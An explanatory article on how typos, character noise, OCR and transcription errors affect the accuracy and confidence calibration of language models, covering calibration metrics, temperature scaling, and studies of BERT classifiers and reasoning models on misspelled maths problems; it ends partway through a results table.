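# How typos, character noise and degraded text affect the calibration of language models

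## What surface corruption is and how calibration is measured

Surface corruption is a change to the written form of an input (its spelling, characters, casing or spacing) that is not intended to change what the input asks. Much of the text that language models receive is corrupted in this way. People mistype, leave out accents or write everything in capitals. Scanning software misreads letters, speech recognisers write down the wrong word, and translation systems choose the wrong sense of an ambiguous word.

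Errors in a question can lead a model to a wrong answer. They can also change the answer's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely it is to be right. Software may act on an answer with confidence 0.95 and send one with 0.55 to a person for review. This works only if confidence matches how often answers are right, and that match is called calibration. Developers rarely publish figures on it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

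### Kinds of surface corruption

Typing errors come in four basic forms. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously". A deletion drops a character ("Coorless"), an insertion adds one ("greenm"), a substitution replaces one with another ("ideaa"), and a swap exchanges two neighbours ("furioulsy"). For substitutions, the paper's typo generator picks a letter from an adjacent key, and it swaps only letters that a ten-finger typist hits with different hands, whereas simpler generators don't account for keyboard layout.

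Casing errors keep the letters but change which ones are capitalized, as in "wHAT is the CAPITAL of france?" Spacing errors also keep the letters but add or remove spaces, as in "What isthe capi tal of France?"

Software can also corrupt text. Optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, can read "modern" as "modem" because r and n printed close together look like an m. A speech recogniser can write "flour" for "flower". A spelling checker won't flag either error, because both results are real words. A translation system may render the German "Bank" as "bank" in a sentence about a park bench. Translation errors are a less clear case of surface change because they replace whole words, but they arise in the same way, when someone puts a question through a process that should preserve its meaning.

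Even a one-letter error can change a model's input considerably. A tokenizer first splits the text into units called tokens, which the model then processes. A common word is often a single token, while its misspelling may be split into several.

Severity is the amount of alteration, and it is hard to interpret without its unit. Zhao and colleagues measure typos per word, so a rate of 0.1 means one typo for every ten words. Other researchers alter a share of the characters, which is much harsher at the same percentage. If every character has a 10% chance of damage, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). For scans and transcripts, the usual units are the character error rate and the word error rate. Each is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the degraded text into the correct one, divided by the length of the correct text in characters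 or in words. A transcript that has "she picked a red flour" for "she picked a red flower" has a word error rate of 0.2 and a character error rate of about 0.09, counting spaces.

A flip occurs when corrupting the input changes the model's answer. Restoration means correcting the input text before giving it to the model.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Token-probability confidence is based on the probability a model gives each possible next token as it generates text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore tend to score low, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. For multiple-choice questions, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, compute a score for each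 answer code, such as "B)", from its token probabilities and convert the scores into numbers that add up to 1. The option with the largest number is the answer, and that number is its confidence. The choice of tokens also matters. For mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports particularly strong overconfidence when the estimate is based on the answer tokens.

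Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model produces on request. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prompts the model with the question and its own answer, requests a score from 0 to 100, and divides that score by 100. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. P(True) counts as token-probability confidence, even though it also involves a request, because the model doesn't write the score itself.

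To measure sampling agreement, the experimenter asks the model the same question n times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the most frequent answer occurs. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as that count divided by n, so seven identical answers out of ten give 0.7. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that even random guessing among four options yields agreement of about one quarter, so the scale does not start at zero.

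These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer because they measure different things. A token probability measures how likely a string is after the preceding text, so a correct answer that can be worded five ways splits its probability among them. A stated number is itself generated text. Agreement measures stability, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times in a row scores 1.0.

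Token scores depend heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varying only the text before the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence was better calibrated. A typo also changes the text before the answer, but Kim and Kang varied instructions, not spelling, so their figures don't estimate the effect of typos.

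Agreement can also mislead, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Ding analysed repeated answers, 50 per question, to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, agreed with each other, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding also compared the three approaches on 50 of these questions, using a smaller model from the same family. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, and the stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the questions, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is best. The results do suggest that a finding about one kind of confidence may not hold for another, on clean text and presumably on damaged text too.

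### Calibration and its measures

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration. A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it does not show whether any single answer is right. A system is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

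Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. One sorts the N answers into M bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and zero is the best value. Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the estimate comes out too high when there are few answers per bin. Using a different version of the formula can also change the result of a comparison. The value can be low over all users even when the model is overconfident for one group of writers.

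The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For multiple-choice questions, Brom and Yu and colleagues use a variant that sums the squared distances over all options. Its values range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 and are not comparable with those of the formula above.

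Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. The value of −log p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. NLL therefore penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score, which has an upper limit. Both scores are lowest on average when the model reports the true probabilities. But they also depend on accuracy, so a rise in either doesn't prove that calibration has become worse.

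AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it ranks them no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.2 from each leaves it unchanged but may make calibration much worse.

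Temperature scaling is the most common repair. Guo and colleagues recommended it as a simple recipe after comparing several methods. One divides the model's scores for the options by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_T(y)=\frac{\exp(s_y/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T)}$$

Temperature scaling usually uses the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out questions. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are nine to one. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving three to one, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The highest-scoring option still ranks first, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes.

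### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and 88 of these are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 58 are right. Each group makes up half of the answers and has a gap of 0.02 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.02.

Now suppose typos in the questions lower accuracy to 0.75 in one group and 0.45 in the other. If confidence stays at 0.9 and 0.6, both gaps grow to 0.15, and so does ECE. If confidence instead falls by 0.13 along with accuracy, to 0.77 and 0.47, ECE remains 0.02. In that case the model is as well calibrated as before even though it makes 80 mistakes instead of 54, so neither calibration nor accuracy can substitute for the other.

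A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model got 120 of the 200 noisy questions right, an accuracy of 0.60. If it assigned every answer a confidence of 0.60, all the answers would fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and ECE would be zero. But AUROC would be 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one would be a tie.

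| Situation | Confidence in the two groups | Right answers out of 200 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.90 and 0.60 | 146 | 0.02 | 0.175 | 0.69 |
| Noise, confidence unchanged | 0.90 and 0.60 | 120 | 0.15 | 0.240 | 0.66 |
| Noise, confidence falls with accuracy | 0.77 and 0.47 | 120 | 0.02 | 0.218 | 0.66 |
| Noise, same confidence for every answer | 0.60 and 0.60 | 120 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

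In this example, the overconfident system and the one with constant confidence happen to get the same Brier score. The score penalizes the first for badly scaled confidence values, which still rank the answers to some extent, and the second for giving every answer the same well-scaled value, which can't rank them.

Real systems show a similar pattern. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested LLaDA 8B on 400 grade-school mathematics problems, with and without swapped characters. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. With swapped characters, accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373, but average token-probability confidence barely changed, from 0.988 to 0.982. ECE therefore rose from 0.428 to 0.610, and AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.575. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on the noisy problems to 0.133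 but left AUROC at 0.575. Yadav and colleagues also trained a small detector on the model's internal states to recognise noisy inputs. Used as a confidence score, it had the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared, but it was close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The detector flags damaged questions, which the model can still answer correctly.

### Recoverable and destroyed information

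Damaged text does not always call for lower confidence. "Coorless green ideas" has only one plausible reading, so a good model should stay accurate on such inputs and therefore has no reason to lower its confidence. But if a scanner smudges the dose in a question about medication, no reader can reconstruct the figure from the text. Some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable, and confidence should fall with it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a related distinction between uncertainty from ambiguity in the input, which no improvement to the model can remove, and uncertainty from the model's own lack of knowledge.

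Experimenters try to keep the original meaning recoverable. Zhao and colleagues put no typos in numbers, whether written as digits or words. Yu and colleagues, who work on French, also protected numerical values and ruled out some changes that produce a different word, such as the loss of the apostrophe that turns *d'eux* ("of them") into *deux* ("two"). Reviewers then compared the altered questions with the originals, accepting misspellings that a reader could undo and rejecting clear changes to the task. Some changes are harder to classify, such as the loss of the accent that turns *divisé* ("divided") into *divise* ("divides"). Yu and colleagues left these in for the reviewers to assess in context.

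Brom states the limit mathematically. For every input, some option has the highest probability of being correct, given everything the input contains. No method of answering can be right more often than the average of these highest probabilities. If damage leaves two of four options equally likely and rules out the others, the limit for that question is 0.5, and a calibrated model should report 0.5 confidence. Restoration from the damaged text alone cannot raise this limit, although it may help a weak model get closer to it. Going back to the original page or recording can raise it, because that adds information.

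Some damage is difficult to handle because it leaves no trace. When a scanner turns a 1 into a 7, the question remains well formed, and a model may solve it correctly as written but still miss the reference answer, which belongs to the original question. The right level of confidence depends on how reliable the source is. If one question in twenty contains a wrong number, and a wrong number always leads to a wrong answer, even a flawless solver should not report confidence above 0.95. Yadav and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with ordinary typos, where the model turns the misspelled problem into a coherent but different one, solves that consistently, and reports high confidence. They propose this to explain their results but did not test it separately.

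Experiments on corrupted text differ in their models, their languages and the source of the errors. Many measure only accuracy, so they can't show how corruption affects calibration. Those that also measure confidence can show whether a model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy when the text is damaged, or stays the same.

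## BERT classifiers on text with swapped characters

Researchers measured calibration at several levels of damage with photographs before they did so with text. The early text experiments used BERT, a Google model from 2018, and RoBERTa, a variant from 2019. Developers train these models further on labelled examples of a single task, and the models then give each possible label a probability instead of writing an answer. The largest probability serves as the model's confidence, much like token-probability confidence in a model that generates text.

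### A design from image recognition

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs for testing image classifiers. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and camera noise, at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each image therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the same correct label as the original. To test a classifier, they measured its error first on the clean images and then for every corruption at every level.

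ImageNet-C measures errors, not confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used a companion test to measure how often small changes flip a classifier's answer. They deliberately left predicted probabilities out of that test because networks differ in calibration.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after applying 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity rose, accuracy fell and ECE increased. Across all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 0.127 without correction and 0.049 after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on clean images. In the worst quarter of the versions, however, ECE was still at least 0.180 after scaling. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered this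 threshold to 0.110.

The same paper tests a text classifier, but on newsgroup posts about unfamiliar topics, not misspelled ones. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) also changed the kind of text rather than adding spelling errors. When BERT moved from one collection of sentence pairs to another, its accuracy fell from 90% to 74% and its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.082.

### How quickly typos lower BERT's accuracy

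Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, studied misspellings but measured only accuracy. Their main test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences that a model has to classify as positive or negative. They added up to ten typos to each sentence. In separate versions of the test, they damaged the words with the largest gradients, the words with the smallest gradients, or words picked at random. The gradient measures how strongly BERT's error responds to a small change in a word.

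| Maximum typos per sentence | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, while ten typos in unimportant words lowered it by nine. The last figure for random words is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because of how Sun and colleagues generated the typos. For each word, their program tried a range of possible typos and stopped as soon as one changed BERT's answer. If none did, it kept one of them and moved on to another word. Only the choice of word was random. The table therefore shows how many sentences BERT still classified correctly after a search for a harmful typo,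 which is a much harsher test than ordinary careless typing.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer is part of the problem. BERT's tokenizer splits the misspelling "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little in common with "inspire". Ten human readers also tried to spot typos, with three seconds per sentence. With up to five typos per sentence, they noticed errors in about 41 of 100 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words, but in only 19 when they were in the most influential words, where typos hurt BERT most.

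How much accuracy BERT loses also depends on the task. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the model marks the answer in a passage, one typo in the question reduced exact matches from 80.4% to 35.6% even when the program chose the word to misspell at random. None of these figures measures whether BERT also became less confident.

### Confidence at five levels of noise

In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied calibration in noisy text classification. They knew of no earlier study of the subject. Their first experiment used BERT and the Emotion dataset of English Twitter messages, which are labelled as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. They added noise to the 4,000 test messages with CharSwap, a method in the software package TextAttack, at levels from 10% to 50%.

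CharSwap substitutes and deletes characters as well as swapping them. In the paper's example sentence, a swap turns "take" into "tkae", a substitution turns "feeling" into "beeling" and a deletion turns "baby" into "bby". At the highest noise level, the end of the sentence reads "Cbxel to tkea cuaF of this pYbby".

| Noise level | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Upper limit on average confidence |
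|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.835 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.678 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.516 | 0.291 | 0.284 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.373 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.61 |

Zhang and colleagues do not give the average confidence, but accuracy and ECE put limits on it. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than ECE. The last column gives the upper limit, accuracy plus ECE, for the model before temperature scaling. On clean text, accuracy minus ECE gives a lower limit of 0.91. Average confidence therefore fell by at least about 0.30 between clean text and the highest noise level, while accuracy fell by 0.62.

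BERT did become less confident, but probably too late. If it was overconfident in every bin, the last column shows its actual average confidence. This is plausible, because lowering its confidence on noisy text later improved ECE a great deal. In that case, confidence fell by no more than 0.05 over the first two noise levels, while accuracy fell by 0.25. Confidence then dropped much faster, and between the last two levels it fell more than accuracy did, which is why ECE went down slightly at the end. A user would have had the least warning at mild noise, where most messages are still readable and trusting the classifier might seem reasonable.

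Temperature scaling made almost no difference at any level of character swapping. The temperature was fitted on clean Emotion messages, where BERT was already well calibrated, so its value was only 1.03. With two options, that changes a confidence of 0.90 to 0.894. The model needed a much larger correction on misspelled messages, which could not be estimated from clean ones.

The result was less stark on the paper's other two tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and AG-News (classifying news articles by topic). BERT's temperatures were 1.52 and 1.71 respectively, indicating that it was overconfident even on clean text. Applying these temperatures to noisy text reduced average ECE by about 40%, which helped but was not enough. How well a clean-text temperature works under noise seems to depend on the model and the data. Yu and colleagues later found that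 such temperatures transfer to misspelled French.

### Adjusting the temperature to the noise

Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labels for the noisy texts. It starts with the ordinary temperature for clean text, T_c. The model then processes each clean text and its noisy version, and the experimenter compares the two sets of output probabilities. The average difference, d, sets the new temperature:

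$$T_n=(1+d)\,T_c$$

If noise leaves the outputs unchanged, d is zero and the temperature stays the same. A larger difference raises the temperature, which lowers the model's confidence on the noisy texts.

There are two versions of d. One uses predictive uncertainty, which the paper measures as entropy. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it gives every label the same probability. For a clean text with entropy H_c and a noisy version with entropy H_n, the difference is

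$$d=\frac{H_n-H_c}{H_c}$$

Suppose the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on clean text and 0.8 and 0.2 on the noisy version. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.500, so d is 0.54. If the average d over all the texts were also 0.54, a clean-text temperature of 1.03 would become 1.59, and the confidence of 0.80 would drop to 0.71. The method assumes that the model's uncertainty correctly rises on noisy text, but by too little.

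The other version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. A mathematical function called a kernel turns every point into a long vector. One averages the vectors for each distribution and takes the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert$$

Here, MMD compares the model's output probabilities, not the texts themselves. Entropy measures only how spread out those probabilities are. MMD also detects a change from a confident "joy" to an equally confident "anger", which doesn't change entropy.

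Zhang and colleagues' full test combined three tasks, two models, four kinds of noise and five noise levels. They compared their method with ordinary temperature scaling and with ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with a uniform distribution. The ECE values below are averages over all kinds and levels of noise.

| Task and model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | Entropy version | MMD version |
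|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.133 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

The entropy version reduced ECE by 46% on average compared with ensemble temperature scaling. On Emotion with BERT, it raised the average temperature from 1.03 to 2.69, while the MMD version raised it only to 1.39 and improved calibration only slightly. The entropy version's advantage over ensemble temperature scaling in this setting came from the four higher noise levels, and it was no better at the mildest.

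On QNLI, the MMD version used a lower temperature and did better, so the entropy version probably overcorrected. A developer can't tell from the formula which version to choose. Testing both on labelled noisy texts would show which is better, but a developer with such texts could fit a temperature to them directly.

A more serious problem is that the method compares each noisy text with its clean original, which a deployed classifier would not have. If it did, it could classify the clean text instead. Developers could add artificial noise to their own clean texts, but they would have to guess what kinds of errors users make and how many. The paper also reports no AUROC, so it does not show whether the corrected confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

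### What a severity-graded suite needs

The measure of severity has to be clear enough for someone else to reproduce the damage. Sun and colleagues count typos per sentence, so the same count affects a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one. Zhang and colleagues use a percentage, but it isn't the share of words damaged. In their 16-word example sentence, six words contain errors at 30%, 40% and 50%, and only the damage within those words grows. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) defines its typo level more precisely, as the share of words with a one-character error. At 5%, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. Developers of a test suite should also publish the rate they achieved, as Yu and colleagues do. Their target was 10% of words, and the actual rates were 9.96% for missing accents and 10.14%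 for typos.

Clean results for the same items are just as necessary, because a weak model can do badly on noisy text for reasons unrelated to the noise. Yu and colleagues also nest their noise levels. The more heavily damaged version of a question keeps every error from the lighter version and adds others, so a difference between the levels cannot come from an unlucky choice of words to damage in one of them.

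Even with matched items, a small rise in ECE, such as 0.02 on a few hundred items, may be due to chance. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark that varies the wording of questions, estimates how much ECE arises from chance alone. With 500 items, its estimates range from 0.002 to 0.049, depending on how the model's probabilities are distributed. The rise from 0.020 to 0.099 in Zhang and colleagues' first step, on 4,000 messages, is well above that range.

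Researchers also have to check that the original answer is still correct after the text is damaged. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image models, left out the highest level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hid the object in the picture. Typos can likewise hide what a text says, and a typo that turns "not" into "now" even reverses a sentence's meaning. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, therefore protects negations from typos. Yu and colleagues had three people review a random sample of 210 questions with both damaged versions, plus 26 for which an automatic check had failed. Zhang and colleagues describe no such check, so some of the accuracy lost at their higher noise levels may come from text that no reader could have classified correctly.

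Results for different kinds of noise should be kept separate. Of the four kinds in Zhang and colleagues' full test, only CharSwap misspells words. The others replace, insert, delete or reorder whole words, and one turns "snap out of it" into "snapshot out of it". The 46% improvement is therefore not specific to typos. CharSwap reduced BERT's accuracy on Emotion the most, so the average of all four understates the effect of misspelling there. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, also mix typos with missing words. They tested GPT-5-mini on four sentiment datasets, five times at each noise level, and accuracy fell significantly on all four, but it is unknown how much of the drop was due to spelling. Despite the paper's title, they tested whether accuracy falls as noise increases and did not measure calibration in the sense used here.

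Few suites for text meet these conditions and also report calibration. Yu and colleagues compare their French benchmark with eight earlier ones, and only the one by Zhang and colleagues assesses predicted probabilities. Two further tests from 2026 examine decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each without writing text. Brom adds typos to 10% of words, and a mixture of errors to 10% or 20%, to test whether confidence thresholds chosen on clean text still meet a 95% target. Delaunay puts typos in 5%, 10% and 20% of the longer content words and measures the change in accuracy and ECE. He also found that in four of the five models he tested, the number labelled "confidence" measures how concentrated all the probabilities are, so users could mistake it for the probability of the chosen option. One answer with a probability of 0.896 had a "confidence"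 of 0.632.

*BRUCE* (2026), a suite for models that answer scientific questions about pictures, scores the absolute change in ECE from the clean condition to each corrupted one. A model whose calibration improves under corruption therefore gets the same penalty as one whose calibration worsens by the same amount. The recent text suites by Yu and colleagues, Brom and Delaunay all give the model a fixed set of answers to choose from, which makes confidence easy to compute but leaves out models that have to work out an answer for themselves.

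## Reasoning models on misspelled mathematics problems

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. On a misspelled mathematics problem, this gives the model a chance to recover the intended meaning, but it also adds steps at which a misreading can lead to a wrong result.

Typos seem to hurt mathematics more than simpler tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that seven typos per ten words lowered the accuracy of OLMo models by less than 10 percentage points when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school mathematics problems, the same rate of typos cut the accuracy of Qwen models from about 40% to 27%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of unaltered problems from GSM8K, an English set of the same kind. Keyboard errors lowered this to 70.6%, and swapped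 letters at the same severity setting to 56.9%. Adding filler words had almost no effect (84.0%), so the extra length of a damaged prompt does not explain the loss. Typos hurt stronger models less. At the highest typo rate in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), the best models lost 5 to 7 points on GSM8K and the weaker ones 18 to 19. None of these results concerns the models' confidence.

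*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and confidence. Two of its authors also worked on the 2023 study of BERT's calibration, but the models in *DisCal* have to work out a number instead of choosing a label.

### One wrong character in 30% of the words

The noise program picks 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in a problem at random and makes one character-level deletion, insertion, substitution or swap in each. It leaves numbers alone so that the problem keeps its solution. At 30%, about six of the 22 non-numerical words in one of the paper's examples contain an error.

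The problems come from GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and AIME (a competition for strong American secondary-school students). The main tests use four open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model.

Zhang and colleagues' basic measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities of the final answer, which the model puts in a marked box. These probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the model's own reasoning.

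On clean GSM8K problems, the DeepSeek 7B model was right 85.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.097. With errors in 30% of the words, accuracy fell to 59.1% and ECE rose to 0.358. As with BERT, accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin:

- Clean problems: 0.857 + 0.097 = 0.954
- Misspelled problems: 0.591 + 0.358 = 0.949

Accuracy fell by almost 27 points and confidence by half a point. The assumption about the bins is plausible when nearly all confidences are close to 1, and even without it, 0.949 is an upper limit for the misspelled problems. BERT's confidence eventually fell as the damage increased, but here the probability of the final answer barely reflected the drop in accuracy, much as with the diffusion model that Yadav and colleagues tested.

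### What the probability of a final answer measures

One explanation is that the model's working already states an answer before the model writes the boxed answer. If the model misreads a problem and ends its working with "so the total is 540 metres", the number in the box is almost certain to be 540, whether or not 540 is right. The high probability shows only that the answer follows from the reasoning, which may not fit the problem.

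This can be put more precisely. Let x be the question, r a chain of reasoning that the model might write, and a an answer. The overall probability that the model gives answer a is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Token-probability confidence after reasoning is P(a | x, r), the probability of answer a given problem x and the one reasoning chain r that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of the possible chains lead to one answer and 40% to another, and confidence is close to 1 after every chain. A second run would still often give a different answer. Sampling agreement estimates the probability of an answer across all possible chains, so it can detect this uncertainty. Typos may change which chains the model is likely to write without making any single chain less conclusive.

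Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains an interpretation for misspelled problems. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) provide direct evidence for it from clean inputs in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that answer questions about pictures. They took 3,900 answers in which the model had mentioned its final answer during its reasoning, blanked out every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. To measure how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, they used a score that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

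| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Question only, no reasoning | 0.498 |
| Question and full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with equally many random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

Removing the mentions reversed most of the harm from reasoning. The last three rows cover the same answers, so a change in accuracy cannot be the cause. The effect was less clear on a set of visual mathematics problems, where blanking out random tokens also did considerable harm, perhaps because it removed steps needed for the solution.

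Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in text models, including an 8B model from the same DeepSeek series. When this model reasoned before answering science questions, its accuracy rose from 67% to 88%, and the entropy of its probabilities for the options fell by 93%. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 because wrong answers received very high probabilities too. This comparison is weaker than the one by Welch and colleagues because reasoning changed which questions the model got wrong, and the remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raises the probability of the chosen option more when that option is wrong.

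Measuring confidence slightly earlier does not solve the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) interrupted reasoning models after 95% of their working and asked for an answer. AUROC was about 0.52, compared with 0.58 once the reasoning was complete. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as estimates of two different quantities and trains models on both. This fits the formula above, because confidence before reasoning covers all possible chains and confidence afterwards covers only one.

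The explanation applies to token probabilities but may not apply to confidence that a model states in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models with extended reasoning state better calibrated confidence than comparable models without it, although they rarely state values below 55%. In contrast, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions they got wrong at every depth of reasoning, models became more confident as they reasoned longer.

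### Five kinds of confidence on the same problems

Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of the boxed answer with four other confidence measures. Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole response. Semantic entropy groups the answers from five separate responses by similarity of meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The program converts both entropies into confidences with the formula e^(−entropy), so zero entropy gives a confidence of 1. In self-critique, the model re-examines its answer and states a confidence from 0 to 100. Sampling agreement also uses five responses.

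The table gives the results for the DeepSeek 7B model with errors in 30% of the words. The last row is the paper's own method, DisCal, which combines sampling with the probability of the boxed answer.

| Confidence | SVAMP: ECE | SVAMP: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.267 | 0.644 | 0.358 | 0.577 | 0.472 | 0.685 |
| Token entropy | 0.113 | 0.654 | 0.249 | 0.693 | 0.253 | 0.692 |
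| Semantic entropy | 0.226 | 0.574 | 0.368 | 0.571 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Self-critique | 0.237 | 0.609 | 0.316 | 0.613 | 0.253 | 0.679 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.088 | 0.758 | 0.141 | 0.812 | 0.282 | 0.744 |
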